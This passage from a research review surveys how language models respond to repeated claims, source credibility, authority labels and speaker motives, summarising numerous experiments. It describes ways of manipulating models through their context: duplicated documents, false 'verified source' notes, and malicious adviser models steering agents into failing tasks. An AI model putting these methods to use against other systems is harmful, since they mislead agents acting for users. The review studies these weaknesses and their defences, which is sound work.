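The models' own replies could also affect their ratings. In a published sample conversation, the model reshared the recurring post twice before rating it, and it might then rate the post as true to be consistent with having shared it. A critical comment could instead lower a post's rating. In the same conversation, the model corrected a different post that called a bird a fish. An experimenter could test whether replies affect ratings by inserting the same neutral reply after every post.

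### Offset and tilt

The averages in the table hide a difference between statements that seem false and statements that seem true. Following Griffin and colleagues, Bouleimen and colleagues described it with a straight line:

r' = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

r is a statement's average rating when new, r' is its average rating when repeated, and 4 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the change for a statement rated exactly 4 when new. The tilt measures how the change varies with the initial rating. A negative tilt means repetition has a larger effect on statements that started with low ratings. Griffin and colleagues used 3.5 instead of 4 because their scale ran from 1 to 6.

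For Gemma's truth ratings at temperature 1, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt was −0.365. A statement that Gemma rated 2 when new should therefore rise to

2 + 0.868 + (2 − 4) × (−0.365) = 2 + 0.868 + 0.730 ≈ 3.6

and one that it rated 6 should barely change:

6 + 0.868 + (6 − 4) × (−0.365) = 6 + 0.868 − 0.730 ≈ 6.1

On this scale, 2 means "probably false", 3 "possibly false" and 4 "uncertain". Five appearances move Gemma's rating of a claim from "probably false" to nearly "uncertain", which is a large shift but still short of rating the claim as true. Repetition might therefore change little in a simulation where agents share only claims they rate as true, but a lot in one where they share any claim they don't firmly reject.

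The formula also shows why comparing average increases across scales can mislead. Gemma's offset for importance was 0.882, about the same as for truth, so repetition would raise both ratings by about the same amount for a statement that starts at the midpoint of both scales. The average increase was smaller for importance largely because new statements started higher on that scale, at about 4.5 compared with 3.8 for truth, and because the tilt was steeper, at −0.550. If the average importance rating had also started at 3.8, the formula would predict an increase of about 1.0, slightly more than for truth.

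So at equal starting points, Gemma's response no longer looks specific to truth when compared with importance, though it still does when compared with interest and sentiment, whose offsets were 0.348 and 0.593. Importance is the weakest of the three controls in a social feed, so this doesn't refute the classification of Gemma, but it shows how much the classification depends on the choice of comparison.

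Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Gemma is the best of the four models for simulating misinformation, but Gemma's truth offset is more than three times the 0.26 points that Griffin and colleagues measured in people with the same statements. The scales and number of exposures differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Llama's truth offset at temperature 1 was also 0.26, but its sentiment ratings fell, while people's did not.

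### Predicting a rating

Bouleimen and colleagues also estimated where the variation in ratings came from. The factors they controlled (the model, the rating scale and whether a statement was repeated) together explained 6.4% of it. Differences between statements explained 24.3%, and differences between the feeds of posts around them explained 25.3%.

This makes single ratings hard to predict. In a preliminary analysis of the three open models, ratings of the same statement varied between feeds with a standard deviation of about one point, which is as large as Gemma's repetition effect. The difference between a statement's rating when repeated in one feed and its rating when new in another could easily be zero or twice the average effect.

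Averages are more predictable because differences between feeds tend to cancel out. Forecasting the result in a particular feed requires knowing which of its features matter, and the experiment wasn't designed to identify them. Varying one feature at a time, such as the share of obviously false posts around the claim, would help identify them.

The ratings were practically identical across the three runs of the same feed, even at temperature 1, so the 336,000 ratings contain much less information than their number suggests. The researchers fitted Gemma's line to all 100 statements and held none back to test it. The GPT-3 experiment used the same 100 statements, so nobody yet knows whether either result would hold for a different set.

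### Larger models

All four models were small. The three open ones have between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and GPT-5-nano was built for speed and low cost. Bouleimen and colleagues chose small models because simulations with many agents need fast ones, and they left larger models and reasoning models to future work.

Nobody appears to have published a truth-rating experiment of this kind on a frontier model. Benchmarks that seem to cover the effect may not measure it. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists illusory truth in its classification of biases, but the dataset it uses for that group tests whether the order of the options changes a model's choice.

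The closest evidence from larger models concerns documents rather than bare statements. Many assistants search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected web passages on disputed yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and for 200 of them gave models up to ten passages that contradicted their initial answer. The passages either came from different web pages or were paraphrases of a single passage.

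All four models changed their answers more often after reading the paraphrases. The rate rose from 62.9% to 69.8% for Llama-3.1-70B, from 67.3% to 73.7% for Qwen3-32B and from 63.7% to 75.6% for Gemini-2.5-FL. Different passages were more effective at changing Llama's answers when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew.

Naphade calls this an illusory truth effect, but other explanations are possible. A model wrote the paraphrases, and its prose may have been clearer than text taken from web pages. The questions also had fewer than five passages per side on average, so the different passages may have run out before the paraphrases did. The models only answered yes or no, so there are no ratings of interest or importance to separate illusory truth from a mere-exposure effect.

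Repetition had less influence when the prompt began with one passage on each side. Llama-3.1-70B then gave relatively more weight to different passages, although some smaller models still sometimes favoured the paraphrases. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repetition can also override a model's preference for more credible sources. As one precaution, Naphade recommends removing duplicate evidence before it reaches the model.

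## Source credibility

Source credibility is the degree to which people consider the origin of a message believable. Research on it goes back to a 1951 study by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss. As *Whose Facts Win?* recounts, their American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. People discount a claim from an untrustworthy source when they first hear it, but the discount fades with time, according to the literature review in Jhang (2026), *Hearsay or Fact?*. The discount has less opportunity to fade when a model reads the claim in a single conversation, because the source's name stays in the prompt beside it.

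An experiment on credibility keeps the claim the same and changes only the source. This separates the effect of credibility from that of message quality, such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Credibility also differs from popularity, since a newspaper can have many readers without being accurate. It differs from motive as well, since a knowledgeable car dealer may still have a reason to mislead a buyer.

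### When deference is sound

Giving more weight to a credible source isn't a bias in itself. Someone who can't check a stranger's date of birth does well to trust the civil registry over a social media post. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be correct. They use Bayes' rule as an ideal standard, without assuming that models follow it:

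P(answer | claim) ∝ P(answer) × P(claim | answer)

Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 70% and options A, C and D 10% each. A source that is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, says C. Bayes' rule raises the probability of C to 75%, so the model should switch. If the source is right only 50% of the time, C rises to 25% and B remains the best answer. If it is right 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing among four options, C falls to about 8%. A model that starts out 99% sure of B should keep its answer even if the 90% source says C.

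So a model can be wrong to follow a source if it ignores the source's reliability or gives too little weight to what it already knows. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested the first of these. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions in five languages, then repeated each question with a sentence saying that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that changed to that option:

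| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Gemma and Claude followed a source more often when its record was better. Qwen followed a source that is usually wrong just as often as one that is nearly always right, which is hard to defend at any level of confidence. GPT-5.4 barely responded to the source's record, either because it was sure of its answers or because it neglected the record. Ravikiran and Vohra didn't measure confidence, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also didn't report how often an irrelevant sentence moved a model to the same wrong option, so the smallest percentages may be noise.

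Shapira and colleagues ran a similar test on four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. All four followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose. In another test, the prompt attributed an answer to a trustworthy source, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. Sonnet 5 adopted the source's answer 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%.

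The lower figure isn't necessarily better. On half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the source gave the right one, so a model that followed the source whenever it was right, and only then, would have adopted 50% of its answers. Even if every answer Opus 5 adopted was a correction, it accepted only 54% of the corrections available.

### Invented facts from invented sources

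In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert invented both the facts and the sources so that models could not rely on their own knowledge. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one attribute at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. In one pair, both tables describe a small business owner called Sarah Kim, but one lists her birth date as October 1986 and the other as August 1987. The model is asked which date is right.

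The heading of each table names its source, which is an invented government agency (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspaper, private individual or social media user. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models chose the altered value 49% to 54% of the time when the prompt included no sources, so neither version was much more plausible than the other.

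The researchers measured the effect of naming the sources with the source preference metric, SP:

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model tends to choose whichever table comes first. When the government's table is first, naming the sources raises the probability of the government's answer from 80% to 86%. When it is second, the probability rises from 30% to 44%. The researchers ran every pair in both orders to balance out this kind of preference. The average SP is (6 + 14) / 2 = 10 percentage points in favour of the government. SP is an influence effect in the sense used so far, and the control is the prompt that names no sources.

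The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models' rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's W of 0.74, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The combined ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer labels, reworded the instruction or drew less attention to the sources. Since the models could not have known the answers, they were deferring to the sources, which seems reasonable for facts such as a date of birth.

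It is less clear whether the models should have answered at all, because nothing in the prompt showed which table was right. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models chose it on fewer than half of the questions.

All 13 models also preferred a table from any named source to one marked "No source available". However, attribution doesn't always add weight. Jhang gave models a short scenario, asked for the probability of a conclusion, and then added a sentence that strengthened or weakened it. The sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model configurations, the probability moved 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less with the second wording. The configurations included OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The results are compatible, because an unnamed speaker gives a claim more support than a statement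 that there is no source, but less than presenting the claim as fact.

*Whose Facts Win?* found that models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and social media users with many followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, so the models weren't just reacting to large numbers. Jhang cites a large test by Ashkinaze and colleagues (2026) in which models could barely tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on popularity as on reliability.

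Personal characteristics had only weak effects. Most models slightly favoured people with academic titles, older people and women, whereas studies of humans have found that people consider men more credible.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, with no tables to choose between. In 139 of 195 cases (15 kinds of comparison for each of 13 models), the stated preference was in the same direction as the behavioural one and significantly stronger. In another 38, both preferences were significant but in opposite directions. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured young people over old people when choosing between tables but rated old people as more credible when asked.

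The reversals mostly occurred where a model behaved differently from the others, so direct questions made the models look more alike than they were (Kendall's W rose from 0.59 to 0.77). A developer who only asks a model which sources it trusts could miss the unusual preferences that most need checking.

### Credibility against repetition

The same researchers then set one government source against two low-ranking ones. If two social media users agree, a model might side with them because there are two of them or because their claim appears twice. The researchers separated these explanations with three versions of the prompt. In each, a single table from a government agency conflicts with the social media side:

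| Social media side | What it adds to a single user's table | Average change in SP (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | A second source and a second copy | 33.9 |
| One table with both users in the heading | A second source | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | A second copy | 30.0 |

Every model favored social media over the government when two different users each had a table. When one table named both users, the models still favored the government. Printing one user's table twice had almost the same effect as showing tables from two users. The separate effects of adding a second source and a second copy total 36.2 points, close to the 33.9 points for adding both together. The shift toward social media with two users' tables is therefore mostly a response to repetition rather than deference to a majority.

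A careful reader would give more weight to a second user than to a second copy, roughly the opposite of what the models did. The result resembles the illusory truth effect in people, although the models chose between two claims and didn't rate either for truth.

The test gives stronger evidence about repetition than about majorities. In the merged version, the only sign of the second user is an extra name in a table heading, which could easily have little effect on a model. A more prominent statement that two people agreed might have had a larger effect.

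Source credibility still had some effect when a claim was repeated. A repeated claim with no source usually outweighed a single claim from a named source, but repetition had an even larger effect when neither claim had a source.

The researchers tried to correct the problem by instructing the models to assess the credibility of the sources, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This moved all the model families back towards the government source, but only the largest Llama model consistently kept its original ranking. An instruction that mentioned credibility but not repetition worked almost as well, which suggests that the longer instruction helped mainly by making the models give more weight to the source, and did little to stop them counting the second copy.

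Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, did more to reduce the effect of repetition. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B so that its answer probabilities when a table appeared twice matched the original model's when the table appeared once. A smaller part of the training objective kept the copy close to the original on prompts without repetition. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

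After training, and with the credibility instruction in the prompt, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points when a government source was set against social media. When the government source was set against information with no source, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, while the preference for the government source without repetition fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. Training on some kinds of source therefore helped with others, but these figures combine the effects of the training and the instruction, and they come from a single small model.

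Removing duplicates, as Naphade recommends, would also work with these identical tables. Real documents are harder to deduplicate, because two reports that make the same claim may be copies or independent confirmations.

### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, attributed the same answers to human experts, friends or other language models. A typical cue was "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The researchers tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on 300 yes/no questions each from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgment).

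The group was right on a random half of the questions whatever its label. The table shows how often the models gave the group's answer when nine respondents were all wrong. The last column gives the range of the four models' error rates with no group in the prompt:

| Dataset | Experts | Other models | Difference (points) | Errors with no group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 20.5 | 10–12% |
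| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 23.5 | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 25.2 | 13–38% |

Friends had about the same effect as other models, within 2 points on every dataset. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that makes a mistake on its own gives the same answer as the wrong group. The influence effect is therefore the figure in each of the first two columns minus the error rate without a group. On BoolQ, this is about 25 points for nine experts and only about 5 for nine other models.

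Llama's answer probabilities show the same order. On BoolQ, nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds towards their answer by an average of 7.97, compared with 3.70 for other models and 2.31 for friends. These shifts multiply the odds by roughly 2,900, 40 and 10. Even a large multiple may not change the answer if the model was initially nearly certain of a different one.

In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. When the human was an expert, tested models that changed their original answer switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS. When the human was a friend, the figures were 40%, 38% and 28%, so most changes were to the other language model's answer. The tested models changed only 7% to 13% of their answers with an expert and 4% to 10% with a friend, possibly because the two opposing answers largely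 cancelled out.

Models also respond to degrees of expertise. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models with endorsements from people at four levels of expertise, including a first-year medical student and a board-certified physician. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 54.3% of questions correctly without an endorsement. A wrong endorsement from the student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 points, and one from the physician lowered it by 35.6 points. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident. A correct endorsement from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points.

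Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but whether it does harm depends on how often physicians are right. With these figures, the endorsement improves the model's accuracy on average if the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. If the physician is right 80% of the time, regardless of how hard the question is for the model, the model's accuracy rises from 54.3% to about 78%, slightly less than it would get by copying the physician.

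Several of the 11 models were reasoning models, and Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability gave little protection. But they measured the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models reason first, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

### False labels

A prompt can falsely call a source an expert, and a model usually can't check. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, the sentence "A subject expert chose option X" changed 41.1% of initially correct answers to the wrong option, while "Most people who saw this question chose option X" changed 12.5%. The expert sentence had the larger effect on every model, with 17.0% against 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and 37.0% against 12.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The majority sentence's small effect fits the merged-table result, since here too the prompt states the wrong answer once and only mentions that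 many people chose it. The models had to answer with a single letter and no extended reasoning, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) had eight models answer trivia questions in their own words. They added a note that read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer, though no one had verified anything. The note changed 44.7% of GPT-5.4's correct answers and 87.5% of Grok-4.20's, but only 0.6% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's. The rate was at least 44% for every model except Gemini. Gemini's rate excludes the roughly 23% of its replies from which the researchers couldn't extract an answer.

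Five open-weight models also received weaker versions of the note. For each model, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording changed the most, even though every version gave the same wrong answer. The models therefore responded to how authoritative the note sounded as well as to the answer it contained.

Some models were influenced much less by a wrong answer from a user who claimed to be a domain expert than by one from a source described as verified. On a matched set of questions, the verified source raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. Grok's rate rose by 79.6 points with the verified source and 0.8 with the user. The cues also differed in how certain they sounded, since the user said only "I'm pretty sure". Even so, a test that measures only deference to users would make both models look far more robust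 than they are to errors from search results or tools.

The effect of a source's authority depends on the claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), as the stated source became more authoritative, up to the World Health Organization, four models moved further towards clearly false claims but further away from claims worded in absolute terms. One possible reason is that a careful institution seems unlikely to have made such an extreme statement.

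### Credible presentation

A source can also seem credible because of how it presents its evidence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed models a workplace discussion in which four sources estimated a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and one disagreed with the rest. They varied whether the dissenting source described a sensible method and whether it added statistics, some of which were impossible.

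In one example, an analyst used a sample of 2,400 customers to put the share at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. The correct interval for a sample of that size is about 4 points wide, not 0.06. All six models identified this kind of error at least 95% of the time when asked to review the claim alone.

The models rarely used this ability when they had to weigh several sources. Pradhan and Goley measured the dissenting source's influence as

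(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the other sources)

which is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it sides with the dissenter. In the 49% example, the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious, then decided on an estimate of 52% to 55%, an influence of between 0.8 and 0.9. Averaged over models and topics, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method increased the source's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

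Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because the models that came to trust impossible statistics less also came to trust valid ones less. In their results, however, a checklist of the exact errors to look for reduced the influence of impossible statistics more than that of valid ones in three of the six models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28 and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. The corresponding falls were from 0.64 to 0.19 and from 0.72 to 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0.48 to 0.26 and from 0.58 to 0.54 for GPT-5.4. These three models could distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones to some extent, but only after someone who already knew the errors had listed them.

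## The perceived motive of the speaker

A source can know the truth and still have a reason to say something else. Psychologists who study how people guard against misinformation therefore distinguish a speaker's competence, or whether the speaker is in a position to know, from the speaker's motive. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the term "motivational vigilance" for discounting what a speaker says according to the speaker's intentions and incentives.

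Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, point out that a vigilant listener accepts claims that withstand scrutiny, so an agent that rejects everything is distrustful rather than vigilant. In their test of seven models, only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling a user's valid corrections from manipulation. The users claimed authority, repeated themselves or cited sources, but had no stated incentive, so the result provides little evidence about motive in particular.

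Studies of motive compare models with both human behaviour and a rational ideal, which people do not always meet. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) reviews research finding that consumers examine a recommendation more closely when its commercial purpose is obvious. But *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites some experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted them too heavily.

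To measure how a speaker's motive affects their influence, a researcher changes what the speaker stands to gain and keeps the message and the speaker's knowledge the same. If a friend profits from a recommendation, the matched control might be the same friend making the same recommendation but earning nothing from it.

### A rational model of advice

Wu and colleagues took their ideal from earlier work on human advice-taking by Kerem Oktar and others. The model starts with the speaker, who weighs the listener's outcome against their own:

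joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener, and at λ = 0 only about themselves. The speaker imagines a listener who takes advice at face value, and favours advice that would lead that listener to actions with a high joint reward. The probability of each piece of advice is proportional to exp(β × expected joint reward), where β sets how strongly the speaker favours advice with a higher expected reward.

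A vigilant listener then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(rewards, λ | advice) ∝ P(advice | rewards, λ) × P(rewards) × P(λ)

A listener who is unsure of the speaker's benevolence or commission averages over the possibilities.

In a simplified case, a product is worth either +1 or −1 to the listener, with equal probability. If the adviser doesn't recommend it, everyone gets a reward of 0. With β = 2, the probability of a recommendation is the logistic function 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × joint reward)). Suppose a self-interested adviser (λ = 0.2) earns a commission worth 1. If the product is good, the joint reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, and the adviser recommends it with probability 0.88. If it is bad, the joint reward is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, and the probability is still 0.77. After a recommendation, the listener's belief that the product is good should therefore rise from 0.5 to only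 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.77) = 0.53.

| Adviser | Recommends if good | Recommends if bad | Belief after a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent (λ = 0.8), no commission | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Benevolent (λ = 0.8), commission of 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Self-interested (λ = 0.2), no commission | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Self-interested (λ = 0.2), commission of 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The commission only slightly reduces the benevolent adviser's credibility. The self-interested adviser is a poor guide even without a commission, because someone with nothing at stake and little concern for the listener recommends almost at random.

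The same arithmetic shows why advice against a speaker's own interest is persuasive. If the self-interested adviser gives up the commission by not recommending the product, belief in its quality should fall from 0.5 to 0.34, almost five times the shift a recommendation causes. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes vigilance similarly, as tracking what a source would normally argue given its interests and asking whether a departure from that is informative. It adds that the inference fails if the source never made the claim.

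### Advice and spied answers

The first of Wu and colleagues' three experiments tested whether models distinguish a message meant to influence them from information they come across by accident. They adapted a game in which two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the number of blue and the number of yellow. Player 1 sees 20 easy pictures, and Player 2 sees 20 harder ones with the same answers. Player 2 makes a first guess, learns either Player 1's advice or, by "spying", the answer Player 1 actually gave, and can then revise the guess. In some games both players earn a dollar if either is right, and in others only the more accurate player earns anything.

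GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. As Player 2, both models, like people, moved less towards advice than towards spied answers, and they moved further when the players' rewards were shared. People had moved about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards spied answers. Reasoning in writing before revising increased Player 1's influence on the models well beyond the human level, and they moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases.

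The instructions made the task easier by telling Player 2 that advice "does not have to be honest" and that spying always showed Player 1's true guess. The models therefore had to act on a warning about motive rather than infer that an opponent might lie. The comparison between advice and spying also isn't fully matched, because a dishonest Player 1 could advise one number and guess another. Showing the same number labelled as advice in one case and as a spied guess in the other would isolate the effect of the label.

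### Sixteen speakers

The second experiment varied both benevolence and incentive. In one scenario, someone who claims to have done a lot of research recommends a credit card and sends a link to the sign-up page. The speaker is a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earns a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The model rates the quality of the offer from 0 to 100 for each of the 16 combinations. Two parallel scenarios use doctors paid by a drug company and estate agents who earn a commission.

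In separate conversations, each language model also rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much the bonus would matter to the speaker. Wu and colleagues used these ratings as λ and the speaker's reward in the rational model, then compared the rational model's predictions with the language model's ratings of the offer. This tests whether a language model's judgments are consistent with its own assessment of the speakers, even if that assessment is wrong. Wu and colleagues also compared the language models' offer ratings with people's.

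| Model | Correlation with people | Correlation with the rational model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.925 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.861 | 0.705 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.643 | 0.326 |

Three small open models did worse than the large non-reasoning ones, with correlations with people of 0.27 to 0.70.

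A high correlation means that the ratings rise and fall together, but they may do so by very different amounts. A model's ratings could run only from 60 to 62 and still correlate almost perfectly with human ratings that ran from 20 to 80. The models also rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, in which only the relationship and the bonus changed from question to question. After a few questions it would have been fairly clear which factors were supposed to matter.

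Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less vigilant. The most striking evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation with the rational model was 0.793 when the prompt addressed it as the person receiving the advice, but −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received the advice. But the researchers limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens of output, which could have cut their reasoning short, and ran them only 10 times per condition, against 40 or more for most of the others. Fewer runs make the averages noisier, which lowers correlations. All these models are also old now, so the result is a poor guide to current reasoning models.

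### Sponsored videos

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 randomly chosen sponsor messages from YouTube videos. To stop the models relying on what they already knew about a product, they replaced the brand names with generic descriptions, such as "a leading virtual private network service" for "NordVPN". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product's quality, the value of the deal to the YouTuber and how much the YouTuber cared about viewers. Each rating came from a separate conversation.

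Correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Wu and colleagues suspected that other details in the text were distracting the models from the motive, so they added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product. The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt format, significantly in eight. GPT-4o's rose the most, from −0.01 to 0.31, but was still far below its result in the 16-speaker test.

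The rational model also fitted the shortest quarter of the messages better than the longest quarter, which supports the distraction explanation. But six of the 24 correlations in that comparison are zero apart from rounding error. This suggests that the fitted model sometimes predicted the same score for every advert, in which case the correlation can't be used to measure vigilance.

Correlations should also be lower with real adverts because motives vary less and everything else varies more. In the credit card scenario, only the speaker and the bonus varied. Suppose that motive gave the ratings there a standard deviation of 10 points, and everything else contributed a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between motive and rating would be 10 / √(10² + 3²) = 0.96. In the adverts, every speaker is a paid YouTuber, while the products range from nutrition powders to video games. If motive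 accounts for a standard deviation of 3 points and everything else for 15, the correlation is 3 / √(3² + 15²) = 0.20, even if the model discounts each motive exactly as it did before.

The gain from the extra sentence shows that this can't be the whole explanation, unless the sentence worked by making the three ratings more alike (the researchers added it to all three questions). Only models rated the adverts, and human ratings would help to settle how much of the fall is a failure. A researcher could also vary the motive within the same advert, for example by stating that the channel earns nothing from it, and measure how far the rating moves. Shopping agents do react to some information of this kind. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites a study by Allouah and colleagues in which sponsored labels and platform endorsements affected them differently.

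### Helpful and malicious advisers

Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether models act on bad advice, instead of asking them to rate offers. The first version of their study, from February 2026, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto goal squares and can get stuck, because boxes can't be pulled. One language model played and was allowed twice as many moves as the best solution needed. Another gave it advice in plain language and was instructed either to help the player or to make it fail. The researchers gave the adviser the correct solution, so that even a model that was poor at solving the puzzles could help or mislead the player effectively.

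The player's vigilance score ranges from −1 to 1. It counts the games in which the player benefited from good advice or succeeded despite bad advice, subtracts those in which the player did the opposite, and divides by the number of games in which the adviser could have made a difference. A player therefore gains nothing by always obeying or always ignoring its adviser.

| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance, no warning | Vigilance, warned that the adviser may be malicious |
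|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Being good at the puzzle did not reliably protect models from malicious advice. Grok 4 Fast had the lowest vigilance score even though it solved nearly every puzzle alone, so almost all its failures under malicious advice were on puzzles it could otherwise solve. A warning that deception was possible was mostly enough to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing results with and without this warning is the closest the experiment comes to isolating motive, because the adviser's instructions were the same in both cases.

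Players also generally used more tokens than they had alone when they solved a puzzle despite malicious advice. They generally used fewer when bad advice turned a success into a failure, as if they had left part of the planning to the adviser.

A rewritten version from October 2026 moved to tasks closer to what agents do at work: navigating websites, shopping online and merging code. It also used newer models, namely Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives their average success rates:

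| Task | No advice | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Code merging | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Online commerce | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| All three | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Malicious advice lowered every model's average. Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to 0% in web navigation but only from 70% to 60% in code merging. Differences between individual models are less certain because there were few trials. Every web navigation rate with advice is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that each model did only four such tasks per condition.

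The models could recognise the bad actions. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to estimate the value of each outcome, the outcomes the malicious adviser wanted averaged −0.47 and those the benevolent adviser wanted averaged +0.54. All six models gave significantly lower values to the malicious outcomes. This resembles the gap that Pradhan and Goley found with impossible statistics.

Robinson and colleagues tried to close the gap with a "vigilance harness", a procedure around the model that uses its own value estimates to decide whether to accept advice. The harness has a parameter, τ, which works best when set to the model's actual success rate without advice. With that setting, the harness raised success under malicious advice from 31% to 67%. It did better than a prompt warning the model about malicious advice in all three work-like tasks, but the warning did better in Sokoban.

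The harness also reduced success under benevolent advice from 91% to 74%. With the harness, success under both benevolent and malicious advice was close to the 71% that the models achieved with no adviser. If half of all advisers were malicious, the average success rate would be about 61% without the harness, 70% with it and 71% for an agent that ignored every adviser. The harness thus protected the agents mostly by making them independent of their advisers, and did much less to help them tell good advice from bad. Without the harness, the models would outperform an agent that ignored all advice only if more than about two thirds of advisers were benevolent.

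In these experiments, a malicious adviser's plan is also a bad plan, so an agent could resist it just by checking its content, without considering the adviser's motive. A sharper test would have advisers with different stated incentives propose the same plan, and would include both sound and unsound plans.

### Motives behind someone else's act

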